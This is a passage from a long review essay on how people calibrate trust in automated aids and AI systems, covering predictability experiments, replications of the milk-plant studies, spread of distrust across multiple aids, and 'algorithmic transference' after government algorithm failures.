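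Stites and colleagues avoided this problem by looking for correlations within each block, where reliability was constant. The earlier brain response no longer correlated significantly with trust. The later one did in only one block, which used the 60% program with concentrated errors. In that block, people whose brains responded less to the program's errors trusted it more (r = −.49, p = .032). This was one of 12 correlations, and the p-value appears to be corrected for only two tests. Correcting for the four blocks would raise it to about .06.

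The correlation is also the opposite of the one de Visser and colleagues found. Either result is easy to explain afterwards, because someone who trusts a program may be more surprised when it fails, and someone untroubled by failures may keep trusting it. Until researchers can predict which will occur, this kind of brain response is a better measure of surprise than of trust.

### Watching without risk

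Participants in both experiments did not need the programs' answers. They had already seen the letter or arrow, made no decision based on the answer, and lost nothing if it was wrong. Jacovi and colleagues argue that asking people whether they trust a model on such a trivial task does not measure trust. By that standard, the Sandia ratings are closer to judgements of accuracy and are weak evidence against a theory about trust under risk. Stites and colleagues acknowledge that their study involved neither risk nor decisions.

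The advance information was probably also less useful because participants had no decision to make. Someone who must choose when to check a program has a reason to remember which letter it gets wrong. But even then the information would have been hard to apply. Suppose the 60% program with concentrated errors handled S better than H, and a user saw only its answers. It would answer "H" 48 times and be right 32 times (67%), and answer "S" 112 times and be right 64 times (57%). The user should therefore trust it more when it answers "H", even though it is worse at identifying H. Fog is a more useful warning sign because Ruth can see it without the aid's help.

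The participants were also unusual. They worked at a national laboratory, took part at their normal hourly pay and had an average age of 40. Many may have been more used to evaluating technical systems than most people. That could have made them better at spotting the pattern of errors without help, so the advance information would have added even less.

### Faith, dependability and predictability

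An older theory suggests that predictability might matter at one stage of using a machine and not at another. In 1994 the psychologist Bonnie Muir proposed that trust in a machine develops as trust between people was thought to, resting first on predictability (how consistent the machine's actions seem), then on dependability (how far one can count on it) and finally on faith (confidence that it will cope with situations not yet seen). When Muir and Neville Moray tested this with a simulated milk plant in 1996, they found that trust rested first on faith and last on predictability. If they were right, an experiment with new users could easily underestimate the importance of predictability.

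Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, a University of Tsukuba doctoral thesis, found neither order. Lee recreated the milk plant, had 12 students run it, and analysed data from nine of them. Dependability was the best predictor of trust at all four points examined, from the first use of the automatic pump to a run in the main experiment. It accounted for 86% to 92% of the variation in trust, compared with 42% to 83% for predictability and 26% to 69% for faith. In a second replication, with 12 engineering students and data from ten analysed, dependability was again the best predictor at most points. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one replication of the 1996 experiment, by Lee and others, and records it as failed.

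The replications give good reason to doubt the original order, but they do not establish that dependability is the basis of trust. Lee measured dependability by asking "To what extent can you count on the pump to do its job?" and overall trust by asking "To what extent do you trust the pump?" These are nearly the same question, so the answers should agree closely at every stage. At two of the four points in the first replication, answers about predictability and dependability also overlapped so much that the analysis could not properly separate them. With nine or ten people, a different predictor could come first by chance.

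Lee suggests the results changed because automation is now much more familiar. The students in the first replication left the pump on automatic about 64% of the time, compared with 12% in the 1996 experiment. But Lee also notes differences in culture and in the plant's default settings, and some of the students could not identify the errors.

Another study in the thesis tested advance information with 56 drivers in a simulated car that steered and controlled its own speed. All the drivers learned that the automation would sometimes hand back control. Half also learned what the warning looked like and that heavy fog, heavy rain or a broken sensor could cause it. The extra information made no difference to average trust (p = .99). This was a weak test, like the one at Sandia, because each driver experienced only one failure in four drives.

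Dependability was usually the best predictor of trust in the car too. However, the thesis prints the same wording for the dependability and faith questions, so differences between the two are hard to interpret. Predictability became more closely related to trust as drivers gained experience. Among drivers with the extra information, it accounted for 41% of the variation in trust before they drove and 69% after the last drive, compared with 45% and 76% among the others. This fits the idea that predictability matters more later, but the figures for dependability also rose, so drivers' answers may just have become more consistent with one another.

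The milk plant provides a more direct comparison between predictable and unpredictable errors. In some runs the display of the pump's flow rate was accurate, in some it was always 10% too high, and in others it was wrong by a random amount. Users can correct for a constant error once they recognise it, but not for a random one. These are the average trust ratings out of 100, calculated from the averages for each condition.

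| Display of the pump's flow rate | First replication | Engineering students |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 83.0 | 83.6 |
| Always 10% too high | 79.0 | 80.0 |
| Wrong by a random amount | 74.9 | 74.7 |

In both groups, trust was lowest with random errors, as expected if predictability matters. (The thesis text gives higher averages for the engineering students, in the same order.) But only the difference between the accurate and random displays was significant. When the errors were in the pump itself rather than its display, trust was slightly lower with constant errors than with random ones, perhaps because the random errors were usually much smaller.

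Running the plant was closer to a situation of trust than watching letters was, since the students had to decide when to let the automatic pump take over and were scored. But they knew that nobody could get hurt and that a poor score carried no penalty. Lee thinks these low stakes may explain why predictability was not the main basis of trust in the plant. Lee cites a 2018 study of professional rail operators, who cannot ignore even minor errors, in which predictability was among the important factors. If Lee is right, people may care more about foreseeing a machine's failures when those failures can harm them, as Jacovi and colleagues' theory implies.

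## A text classifier with random outputs: feeling able to predict and being able to

A machine's predictability can affect a person's trust only if she notices it. The experiments at Sandia and in the milk plant controlled how predictable a machine's errors were, but they give little idea of how accurately people judged that predictability. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, developed a questionnaire to measure how predictable people find a system and compared its scores with how well they could predict it.

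### A scale for perceived predictability

On the questionnaire, users rate six statements, two for each of three facets, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The epistemic and aleatory facets are named after the two kinds of uncertainty, and the effective facet is the user's sense that she can predict the system in practice.

| Facet | What the user feels | Sample statement |
|---|---|---|
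| Epistemic | She has seen enough of the system | "I observed enough system responses to predict how the system behaves." |
| Aleatory | The system behaves consistently | "There is a consistent pattern in the system's behavior." |
| Effective | She can predict the system | "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." |

Schuff and colleagues first asked 20 crowdworkers what understanding an AI system meant to them, and most brought up predictability without prompting. Another 20 described what it means to feel able to predict an AI system. A few liked some unpredictability, and one wrote that AI should be "just unpredictable enough and in the right way". The researchers wrote 60 statements based on these answers and their theory, then cut the list to 12 using ratings by six experts and trials with 25 crowdworkers.

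To choose the final six of 12 statements, the researchers tested them on 200 people using an invented program that sorted coloured shapes into class A or class B. Each person saw one of five sets of examples, predicted the program's output for three shapes, and rated the statements. Perceived predictability was 2.0 points higher for the most consistent set than for the most random one (p < .0001). Doubling the number of examples raised it by only half a point, which could be chance (p = .48). These results are good evidence that the scale detects randomness, but little evidence that it detects how much of a system's behaviour people have seen.

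The three facets correlated at .88 to .90, so people barely distinguished them. One of the two aleatory statements, "I can tell the reasons for the system's decisions", is also closer to understanding than to consistency. Someone like Ruth should rate the facets differently after ten thousand crossings with the erratic lookout aid, because she would have seen plenty of its behaviour and still found no pattern. Neither study included people with that much experience.

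### Predicting how a program reads restaurant reviews

For the second study, Schuff and colleagues recruited 200 people to use a working program that classified restaurant reviews as positive or negative. The program looked up a score for each word, added the scores, and labeled the review positive if the total was above zero. This method makes systematic errors. For example, it labeled "Not bad!" negative, and "I do not like it!" negative but "I don't like it!" positive.

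For 50 participants, the researchers made the program partly random by adding noise to each word's score. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.4 for 25 of them and 0.8 for the other 25, which is large for scores that run from −1 to 1. If we ignore those limits, the noise would change the label of a four-word review with a total score of 0.5 from positive to negative about 27% of the time at the lower level and 38% at the higher one.

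The remaining 150 participants used the program without noise, in six groups of 25. Two groups saw no explanation of its decisions, two saw a heatmap that highlighted the most influential words, and two saw the same information as a bar chart. One group in each pair could also type in their own sentences, though 21% of the people with this option never used it. The groups that used the noisy program had neither explanations nor the option to type in sentences.

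All participants studied 20 reviews with the program's labels and then predicted its labels for 20 test sentences. Afterwards they completed the predictability scale and a questionnaire about their trust in this program. They also completed a scale of subjective information processing awareness (SIPA). Schrills, Sieger and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of a Scale to Assess Subjective Information Processing Awareness of Humans*, describe SIPA as users' sense that a system lets them perceive, understand and predict how it processes information.

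Noise made the program harder to predict. The published coefficients imply that an average participant without explanations predicted about 77% of the labels correctly with no noise, 63% with the lower level of noise and 60% with the higher one. Accuracy was significantly lower at both noise levels than with no noise (p < .001), but did not differ significantly between the two levels. Noise had no significant effect on perceived predictability (p = .67) or on trust (p = .07).

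These null results are less certain than the fall in success, because Schuff and colleagues held SIPA scores constant when they tested the effect of noise on perceived predictability. Two of SIPA's six items concern predictability, and its scores correlated .86 with the new scale. If noise had made people feel less able to predict the program, it would probably have lowered both scores, and the analysis would have attributed much of the fall in perceived predictability to SIPA.

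A very large fall in perceived predictability is still unlikely. Its standard deviation across all 200 participants was 0.89. If the 50 people with a noisy program had scored 2 points lower than the rest, as with the most random shapes, that gap alone would have produced a standard deviation of 0.87 (2 × √(0.25 × 0.75)), leaving almost no variation for ordinary differences between people. But a fall of half a point could easily have gone undetected.

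The trust result has a similar weakness. The analysis controlled for perceived predictability and prediction success, two obvious routes by which randomness could affect trust. The trust questions also had little in common, since a single shared factor accounted for only about 10% of the variation in total scores (ω<sub>h</sub> = .10). Given these problems and a p-value of .07, it is safer to conclude that the study found no clear effect of noise on trust than that it showed there was none.

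### Feeling able to predict, and trust

Across all participants, perceived predictability correlated .56 with trust but only .05 with prediction success (95% confidence interval about −.09 to .19). People's own reports of whether they could predict the program were therefore a very poor measure of their actual ability to predict it.

Yet Schuff and colleagues also report that people who felt more able to predict the program did predict it better (p = .01), while people who trusted it more predicted it worse (p < .01). Both results come from a statistical model that included several variables at once.

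The two findings are compatible because the model holds trust constant and the simple correlation does not. Suppose that, among people with equal trust, each standard deviation of perceived predictability is associated with 0.20 standard deviations more success. Suppose also that, among people with equal perceived predictability, each standard deviation of trust is associated with 0.27 standard deviations less success. Someone one standard deviation above average in perceived predictability will typically be 0.56 standard deviations above average in trust. Their expected success is then 0.20 − 0.56 × 0.27, or about 0.05, standard deviations above average, which matches the observed correlation. These two effects are invented, and the real model also allowed for curved relationships, but opposing effects of roughly this size would explain the near-zero correlation.

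Trust probably made people's predictions worse because of the choice of test sentences. The noise-free program mislabelled exactly half of them. For example, it labels "I don't like this restaurant very much!" positive, but someone who trusted it would expect a negative label. A person who always expected the correct label would have scored 50%. The same strategy would have scored 95% with a program that was right 95% of the time, so this result does not show that trust generally makes people worse at predicting machines.

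The word "predict" can also mislead here, because participants rated predictability after they had finished predicting. When Schuff and colleagues reversed the model, success did not significantly predict perceived predictability (p = .14). This result is not evidence about which one causes the other, because SIPA scores explained much of perceived predictability in the reversed model and left little for success to explain, whereas the fitting procedure gave SIPA no weight in the original model.

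The link between trust and the feeling of predictability is better supported. Trust correlated significantly more strongly with SIPA's questions about prediction (.45) than with those about transparency (.32) or understanding (.35). But people answered all the questionnaires in one sitting, so a generally favourable impression of the program could have raised every score.

Among people who did not type in their own sentences, those given heatmaps as explanations rated the program about 0.3 points more predictable than those given bar charts (p = .01), but they predicted it no better. Heatmaps were also associated with lower trust, which is odd because trust and perceived predictability otherwise rose together. This conflict may come partly from the analyses, since the analysis of each score holds the other constant. If heatmaps made the program feel more predictable but did not change trust,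 people with heatmaps would show less trust than others who found the program equally predictable.

### Why people may not have noticed the noise

Schuff and colleagues suggest that participants had an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people overestimate how well they understand how something works. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated this illusion by asking people to rate how well they understood objects such as zippers and can openers, then to explain in writing, step by step, how some of them work. *Understanding, fast and shallow* recounts that people rated their understanding lower after trying to explain. In the review study, participants could tell at once whether a sentence was positive or negative, and they may have mistaken this for knowing what the program would do. The shapes gave them no such false confidence, because nobody has an opinion about whether a blue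 circle belongs in class A.

The predictions count against a simple version of this account. People who relied only on their own reading would have scored about 50%, and those with the noise-free program scored about 77%, so this group must have learned some of the program's peculiarities from the examples. Still, people can learn a rule and overestimate how well it lets them predict. The average rating of perceived predictability was 5.39, between "generally agree" and "agree", which seems high for people who got between a quarter and two fifths of their predictions wrong.

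The two studies also differed in more than familiarity. The shape program had few possible inputs, so participants could easily see an inconsistency, such as the same blue circle going to A in one example and to B in another. With the reviews, a participant could be sure that the program was random only if she saw the same sentence receive two different labels. Only two or three sentences appeared twice among the 20 examples (the paper mentions two, but its list has three). Any other strange label could have come from the program's trouble with negation. The researchers also compared the shape ratings without holding SIPA constant.

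The contrast with the shapes therefore fits the illusion, but a simpler explanation is also possible: the reviews offered hardly any visible evidence of randomness. An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by showing every review three or four times. If people still rated the noisy program as highly as the steady one, the illusion would be the better explanation. A more direct test would be to ask participants to write down how the program works and then rate it again, as Rozenblit and Keil did.

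### Random outputs and wrong outputs

Schuff and colleagues contrast their trust result with that of *Play MNIST For Me!* (Ford, Kenny and Keane, 2020), which found that people trusted a classifier less when it made more mistakes. Its 349 participants looked at handwritten digits and the program's reading of each one. In the first experiment, 3%, 30% or 60% of the readings were wrong. Trust was significantly lower at 30% and 60% than at 3%, but fell little between 30% and 60%. The second experiment used 25 digits and error rates of 4%, 12%, 20% and 28%. People who saw one error reported more confidence in the program than those who saw three or more.

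One difference is that Ford and colleagues asked participants to judge whether each reading was correct. The participants had been reading digits since childhood, so most of the errors were hard to miss. The people with the restaurant reviews made no judgments during the examples, and they needed to notice inconsistency, which can only be seen by comparing labels.

I think a second difference matters more. Ford and colleagues changed how often the program was wrong, whereas noise in the review program mostly changed which outputs were wrong. The noise-free program mislabelled 10 of the 20 test sentences. If noise reverses 30% of its labels at random, about three correct labels become wrong and about three wrong ones become correct, so it still makes about ten errors. The study of the review program therefore comes fairly close to comparing two systems that are equally reliable but differ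 in predictability, like Ruth's two lookout aids. Trust ratings stayed steady, perhaps because people missed the randomness, or because they noticed something odd but cared only about the number of errors.

Noticing more errors may not always lower people's trust. In a later experiment, reported in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) had 96 English speakers judge a program's readings of ordinary digits and of digits in Kannada, an Indian script they did not know. Each set had 21 readings, 9 of them wrong. Participants recognised about seven of the errors (77%) in the familiar digits and about four (43%) in the Kannada ones, but their trust did not differ significantly between the sets.

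This may still fit the idea that unnoticed errors protect trust, although it seems to count against it. Four noticed errors in 21 is already a rate of 19%, and in the 2020 experiments much of the loss of trust came between one error and the next few. The instructions also described one program that had learned to read symbols, so a participant may have carried her opinion of the program from one set to the other.

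### When users can see the randomness

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can give different answers to the same question, but most chatbots show only one. Showing several answers makes this randomness visible. In *One vs. Many* (2024), 252 people read one or more passages that a model had generated in answer to a question. Inconsistencies between the passages lowered their opinion of the AI's capacity. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) found a similar effect on behaviour, with participants relying less on a model's responses when these were inconsistent.

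Seeing several answers does not lower trust by itself. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed each of 19 people a single answer from GPT-4 and two sets of ten answers to the same question, one set with the similarities highlighted. The order varied. Participants rated their trust after each display, and the ratings did not differ significantly. The sample was tiny and spread over four questions, but the interviews suggest why the effect could go either way. A participant who had asked who invented the lightbulb took the similarity of the ten answers as a sign of reliability. Another said that frequent disagreement between the answers would lower their trust.

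Together with the shape study, this makes it likely that specific trust responds to uncertainty mainly when people can see it, and can stay level when the uncertainty is hidden. A longer trial would not necessarily reveal the uncertainty. Someone who never gives the review program the same sentence twice could use it for years, see hundreds of odd labels, and still believe that each had a reason.

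## Several aids in one system: how far distrust spreads from the one that fails

When users notice an error, they also have to judge how much of the system to distrust. Ruth's ferry might have separate aids for other vessels, water depth and engine temperature, all on one screen. If the depth aid fails, she could lose trust in that aid alone, in everything on the screen, or in automation generally.

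Muir and Moray looked for this kind of spread in their 1996 experiments with a simulated milk plant. Operators supervised a partly automatic pasteuriser and could run its pump automatically or by hand. In Lee's recreation of the plant, the pump could deliver the wrong flow of milk or display the wrong flow rate. Muir and Moray found that any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even if it didn't affect the plant's performance. Operators who distrusted one function of a component also trusted its other function less. But their distrust did not spread to an independent automatic component in the same plant or to other systems.

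John Lee's replications did not reproduce the stages of trust that Muir and Moray reported, which is a reason for some caution about Muir and Moray's other results. However, Lee and Moray's own plant experiments produced a similar finding, that trust in one subsystem could change without trust in the others changing. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) describes these experiments, in which one of three subsystems sometimes failed while the other two worked perfectly.

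### Judging each aid or the whole system

Researchers call trust component-specific when a person judges each aid on its own record, and system-wide when one bad aid lowers trust in all of them. In the strictest form of system-wide trust, the person merges the records of all the aids into a single estimate and applies it to each.

Suppose Ruth has four aids that each give one answer on every crossing. Three are 95% reliable, and the lookout aid is 70% reliable. With component-specific trust, she would eventually trust each aid at its own reliability. With strict system-wide trust, she would trust all four at the average, 88.75%. That is 6.25 percentage points too low for each good aid and 18.75 points too high for the lookout aid. System-wide trust therefore spreads trust as well as distrust, and in this case it raises trust in the lookout aid more than it lowers trust in each good aid.

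The time Ruth loses depends on how she uses her estimates. Suppose checking an answer takes her one minute and always reveals any error, and she checks an aid whenever she expects this to save time. These are her total losses over 100 crossings, from both checks and unnoticed errors.

| Time lost to each unnoticed error | Judging each aid separately | Treating all four as 88.75% reliable |
|---|---|---|
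| 2 minutes | Checks nothing: 90 minutes | Checks nothing: 90 minutes |
| 8 minutes | Checks the lookout aid: 220 minutes | Checks nothing: 360 minutes |
| 10 minutes | Checks the lookout aid: 250 minutes | Checks everything: 400 minutes |
| 30 minutes | Checks everything: 400 minutes | Checks everything: 400 minutes |

Averaging does no harm when errors matter so little that no aid is worth checking, or so much that every aid is. When an error is about 3.3 to 20 times as bad for her as a check, averaging always leaves her worse off. Below about 8.9 times, she doesn't check the lookout aid when she should, and above that she wastes time checking the good ones.

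### Gauges on a flight display

Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, tested the two hypotheses with 36 people who monitored two gauges during a simulated drone flight while also doing a tracking task. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. Participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into one overall estimate of reliability, as strict system-wide trust predicts.

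Keller and Rice also studied this question in a journal article, *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009). The aids in that study were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable, and participants could accept or ignore their advice, according to Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016) in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* One unreliable aid lowered trust in the reliable one. Rice and colleagues point out that there were only two gauges, so the unreliable one made up half the system.

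Later experiments added more good aids. *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011) used four gauges with aids that were 70% or 100% reliable. Information about the aids and feedback on their answers improved people's performance, but how often people agreed with each aid still followed a largely system-wide pattern. *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013) used eight gauges, with one aid 70% reliable and the other seven perfect. The bad aid made people depend less on the perfect ones, more so when it raised false alarms than when it missed real failures.

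These results show that distrust can spread even when most of the aids are perfect, but they don't show that people average the aids' reliability. If people did, each good aid would lose less trust as the number of good aids grew. A perfect aid paired with a 75% reliable one would lose 12.5 points of trust. Each of three perfect aids alongside a 70% reliable one would lose 7.5, and each of seven would lose only 3.75. Evidence for averaging would have to show roughly this pattern. Lopez and colleagues, however, count any spread at all as system-wide trust, so the label covers both a person who judges all four aids by their combined record and one who trusts the good aids only a point or two less.

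Much of this evidence also concerns reliance. Someone flying a drone while watching several gauges may follow one rule for all the aids because it is easier, even if she would rate them differently when asked. Lopez and colleagues observe that people in experiments that found system-wide trust were often under time pressure or had a difficult task or a second task. They also note that only three studies in this literature lasted several days, including Lee and Moray's two, and that these are among the few to find component-specific trust. Keeping track of each aid separately takes attention and experience, and people in a short, busy experiment may have too little of either.

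### Oxygen masks and a fuel light

Winter, Rice and Reid, in *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust*, asked 98 people from European countries to imagine a flight and report their trust in five automated devices: the oxygen masks, autopilot, flaps, landing gear and video screen. For one group, the masks dropped by mistake and the pilot explained that there was no emergency. This group reported less trust across the five devices (p = .003). The loss did not differ significantly between devices (p = .066), so trust in the landing gear seems to have fallen nearly as much as trust in the masks.

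Rice and colleagues repeated the scenario with 94 Americans and gave another 120 a story about a rental car whose low-fuel light came on when the tank was almost full. Average trust was again lower after a failure in both experiments (p < .001), but this time the loss differed greatly between devices. Rice and colleagues conclude that distrust spread, but the average includes the failed device, and they report no separate test of the four that worked. A large loss of trust in the fuel light alone would lower the average, so these two experiments are weaker evidence of spread than the European one.

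Rice and colleagues also tested who is most prone to system-wide trust. Of about a dozen characteristics, including age, income and familiarity with automation, only one predicted a greater loss of trust in the devices that had not failed, and that was how negatively people said they felt when automated devices fail (β = .45 for the flight and .43 for the car). But each participant read only one version of the story, so the study did not measure anyone's trust before the failure. The researchers instead calculated each person's loss by subtracting their rating from the average in the group that read about no failure. Someone who had always distrusted machines would therefore show the same "loss" as someone whose trust had just dropped. The result may reflect general trust in machines and have little to do with how distrust spreads.

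### Four rooms and one voice or four

If distrust spreads because people see several aids as one thing, making the aids more distinct should limit the spread. Lopez and colleagues describe an earlier attempt in which four drones differed in colour, wing shape and size, but distrust still spread between them. They tried different voices instead, reasoning that people would treat each voice as a separate agent.

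In the experiment, 82 students adjusted the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, either by hand or through a voice assistant. Half had one assistant for the whole house, and the other half had a different assistant for each room, each with its own name and voice. All the assistants worked perfectly for the first 12 trials. For the next 48, the living-room lights were set correctly only 60% of the time, while the automation in the other rooms stayed perfect. The students rated their trust in each room's automation from 0 to 100 after each block of trials.

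| Room | One voice: first block | One voice: second block | Four voices: first block | Four voices: second block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room (failed in second block) | 47.2 | 20.9 | 44.7 | 23.8 |
| Bedroom | 45.2 | 67.8 | 46.1 | 41.9 |
| Kitchen | 46.5 | 64.5 | 45.2 | 42.8 |
| Dining room | 45.7 | 63.3 | 43.9 | 41.2 |

With four voices, trust fell significantly only for the living room. With one voice, trust in all four rooms changed, and the good rooms gained about 19 points. Lopez and colleagues conclude that one voice encouraged system-wide trust while four voices encouraged component-specific trust. But if trust were system-wide, the good rooms should have lost trust. Students who heard one voice also distinguished more sharply between good and bad rooms, trusting the good rooms 44 points more than the living room on average, compared with 18 points in the four-voice group.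 The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that separate voices stop distrust from spreading, because distrust did not spread with a single voice either.

Lopez and colleagues did not expect the rise. One of their explanations is contrast, since a reliable aid may look better beside an unreliable one. Another is that trust had started too low and was still rising to match performance. In the first block, the students used each room's automation on only about 35% of trials (roughly four times) and gave a perfect system less than 50 out of 100. In the second block, the one-voice group used the bedroom automation about 24 times and the four-voice group about 17 times. Lopez and colleagues rule out a difference in exposure because the number of voices had no significant effect on use (p = .295), but a nonsignificant result does not show that exposure was equal. No group had an assistant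 that kept working in every room, so it is impossible to tell how much of the rise came from the failures and how much from practice.

The spoken feedback might also have contributed. After each error, the assistant said it had not adjusted the living-room lights correctly. Students in the one-voice group heard this in the same voice that reported success in the other rooms, which may have made the reports of success more believable.

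Students heard about errors only when they used the living-room automation, which they did on about a quarter of trials. They would have met only four or five errors on average, with no penalty for any of them. That was enough to halve trust in the living-room automation, but it may not have been enough to affect trust in the other rooms' automation. Ratings in the four-voice group also varied so much (standard deviations were about 40 points) that a modest spread of distrust could have gone undetected.

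### One assistant for many tasks

A general-purpose AI assistant is like the house with one voice, because people use it for many tasks that it may do well or badly. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) studied how 240 US adults carried expectations from one task to another. The researchers scripted a simulated assistant's answers to fix its accuracy at 30% for detecting grammatical errors, 60% for planning a day's travel and 90% for answering questions about pictures.

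Each participant completed ten trials of each task, and the order varied. On every trial they either answered themselves or let the assistant answer, and then saw the correct answer and the assistant's. Before each task and after each trial, they estimated the chance that the assistant's next answer would be right.

People's estimates at the end of one task partly predicted their estimates at the start of the next. Each extra 10 points at the end of a task predicted 3.0 more points at the start of the next in the main analysis, and 4.3 in a simpler one (p < .001 in both). Two people who finished a task with estimates of 80% and 30% would therefore start the next one about 15 to 22 points apart. That gap would be zero if people treated the three tasks as three separate tools, and the full 50 points if they saw a single tool with a single level of ability.

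General trust could account for part of this link. A person inclined to trust machines will tend to give high estimates at the end of one task and at the start of the next, even if the first estimate does not influence the second. Biswas and colleagues found that each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust was associated with an estimate 8.4 points higher at the start of a task. Their main analysis allowed for different baselines between people, which reduces this problem but probably does not remove it, because each person changed tasks only twice. They found that neither AI literacy nor enjoyment of thinking explained the link, but they do not report checking general trust in the same way.

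The varied task order provides better evidence that experience mattered. The assistant's actual accuracy on the previous task also predicted people's estimates at the start of the next, when the analysis left out their beliefs at the end of the previous task. Because the first task was chosen at random, differences in general trust are unlikely to explain this. Actual accuracy did not improve the prediction once the analysis included those beliefs, as one would expect if performance on one task affects expectations of the next by changing what people believe about the assistant.

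These carried-over expectations can last because participants revised their estimates slowly. Biswas and colleagues asked them in advance what they would believe after one correct answer and after one wrong answer. From these predictions, they used a Beta model like Guo and Yang's to calculate how far each estimate should move after each trial. The actual changes were about half as large (0.52 of the calculated size). The estimates also affected reliance, since people were more likely to let the assistant answer when they expected it to be right.

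People therefore seem to judge a general-purpose assistant separately on each task, but their trust in it on one task still affects their trust in it on others. The experiment covered only three tasks, with ten trials each and immediate feedback. Without feedback, users would have less chance to notice that the assistant was better at one task than another, and might carry over more trust or distrust between tasks.

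### When distrust should spread

Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset of trust between tasks as the rational benchmark. This is correct only if performance on one task is no evidence about performance on another. When one model does all the tasks, its performance on them may well be related, so a sensible user would carry over some trust or distrust. How much depends on how strongly accuracy on different tasks is correlated in real assistants. The study's scripted accuracies made performance on grammar a poor guide to performance on pictures, but participants could not have known this in advance, so a carry-over of 30% or 40% is not clearly a mistake.

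Ruth's aids show how shared parts can justify a loss of trust. Suppose her depth aid and lookout aid run on the same computer. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the computer is faulty, in which case each aid will be wrong on half its crossings. If the computer is sound, each will be wrong on 5%. Before seeing either aid in use, she expects the depth aid to be wrong on about 7% of crossings (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.05).

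The lookout aid then makes an error. This raises the probability that the shared computer is faulty from 5% to about 34% (0.025 / 0.0725), so Ruth should now expect the depth aid to be wrong on about 21% of crossings, even though it has made no errors. If the two aids had separate computers and nothing else in common, her estimate for the depth aid should stay at 7%.

This kind of distrust should not last. If the depth aid is right on the next ten crossings, the probability that the shared computer is faulty falls below 0.1%, because the aid would rarely be right ten times in a row with a faulty computer. Shared parts can therefore justify distrust of an aid with a short record, but they are a poor reason to distrust one that has worked hundreds of times. People who know each aid's reliability also have little epistemic uncertainty about the good aids, so another aid's errors should hardly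 change their trust in them.

Muir and Moray's operators seem to have been sensible in letting distrust spread between functions of the same pump but not to an independent component. Two functions of one pump probably share parts, so a fault in one is some evidence about the other, but much weaker evidence about an independent component.

An operator can also sensibly stop using good aids without losing any trust in them. Lopez and colleagues give the example of a processing plant that is safe only when every subsystem works, where a designer may want operators to stop using all of them once one becomes unreliable. If Ruth needed all four of her aids to be right on the same crossing, and their errors were unrelated, this would happen only 60% of the time (0.95³ × 0.70). She could not tell this from the average of 88.75% or from the lookout aid's 70%. She could still trust the depth aid at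 95% and refuse to make a crossing that depended on all four.

Winter and colleagues call it "to some extent, illogical" for passengers to assume that a failed component is related to the others, which may be too harsh. Oxygen masks and landing gear work independently, but the same airline maintains both, so a passenger who knows nothing else about the aircraft could reasonably take a mask failure as slight evidence of poor maintenance. Distrusting the landing gear nearly as much as the masks is harder to justify. The same reasoning can apply to separate systems if one organisation chose, built or maintains them all.

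## Failures of government algorithms: when one system's error lowers trust in others

People can also hear that a system failed without having used it or anything like it. Government agencies use algorithms to calculate benefits and look for fraud, and newspapers report some of the failures. Different agencies usually buy or build different systems, so an error in one is weak evidence about the rest. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung tested whether people still generalise from such failures, in 13 studies with 3,724 participants. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards. They concluded that people generalise more from one algorithm's failure to other algorithms than from one person's failure to other people, and named this difference algorithmic transference.

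### A cut in home care

In one study, 205 people read a news article, based on real events, about Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and received 56 hours of home care a week from the state of Arkansas. In 2016 the state recalculated her hours and cut them to 32 without explanation. Some participants read that an algorithm had made the calculation, while others read that a person had. The first group then rated how likely an algorithm used by Kentucky was to make wrong calculations, and the second group rated how likely a person employed by Kentucky was to do so.

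On a scale from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely), participants who had read about the algorithm gave an average rating of 5.32, compared with 4.84 for those who had read about the person (p = .01). The difference is modest, since a randomly chosen participant from the algorithm group would give a higher rating than one from the other group about 60% of the time.

The gap was about the same size in two similar studies. In a nationally representative US sample of 300 people, the ratings were 4.81 for algorithms and 4.30 for people, even though the article was about Britain and the question was about Arkansas. Among 202 people who had trained or worked in computing and technology, the ratings were 5.30 and 4.78, so technical knowledge doesn't seem to prevent the effect.

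Everyone in these studies had read about a failure, so we don't know how much the articles changed anyone's expectations. Suppose people who had read no article would have rated a person in Kentucky at 4.50. The table shows three ratings they might have given an algorithm, and what each would imply about the article's effect.

| Rating of an algorithm without the article | Increase for algorithms after the article | Increase for people after the article |
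|---|---|---|
| 4.50 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 4.98 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 5.32 | 0 | 0.34 |

The published averages are compatible with all three rows, but the top row is the only one where an algorithm's failure spreads more than a person's. In the bottom row, participants already expected algorithms to do badly, and the article made no difference.

### Why people might treat algorithms as alike

Longoni and colleagues base their explanation on research on social groups showing that people tend to see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own. In a preliminary survey, 300 people rated how far they belonged to the same group as various algorithms and human workers. The average rating out of 7 was 1.86 for algorithms and 5.34 for humans. If people see algorithms as alike, they should treat one algorithm's failure as evidence about others.

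A simple formula shows how this could work without any dislike of algorithms. Suppose someone thinks that benefit calculations are wrong 38% of the time on average, and then learns that Michigan's were wrong 80% of the time. Her best estimate for Arkansas is

38% + s × (80% − 38%),

where s is the correlation she assumes between the error rates of different systems. If she thinks algorithms are fairly similar and sets s at 0.5, she should expect 59% of Arkansas's calculations to be wrong. If she thinks people vary more and sets s at 0.1 for them, she should expect 42%.

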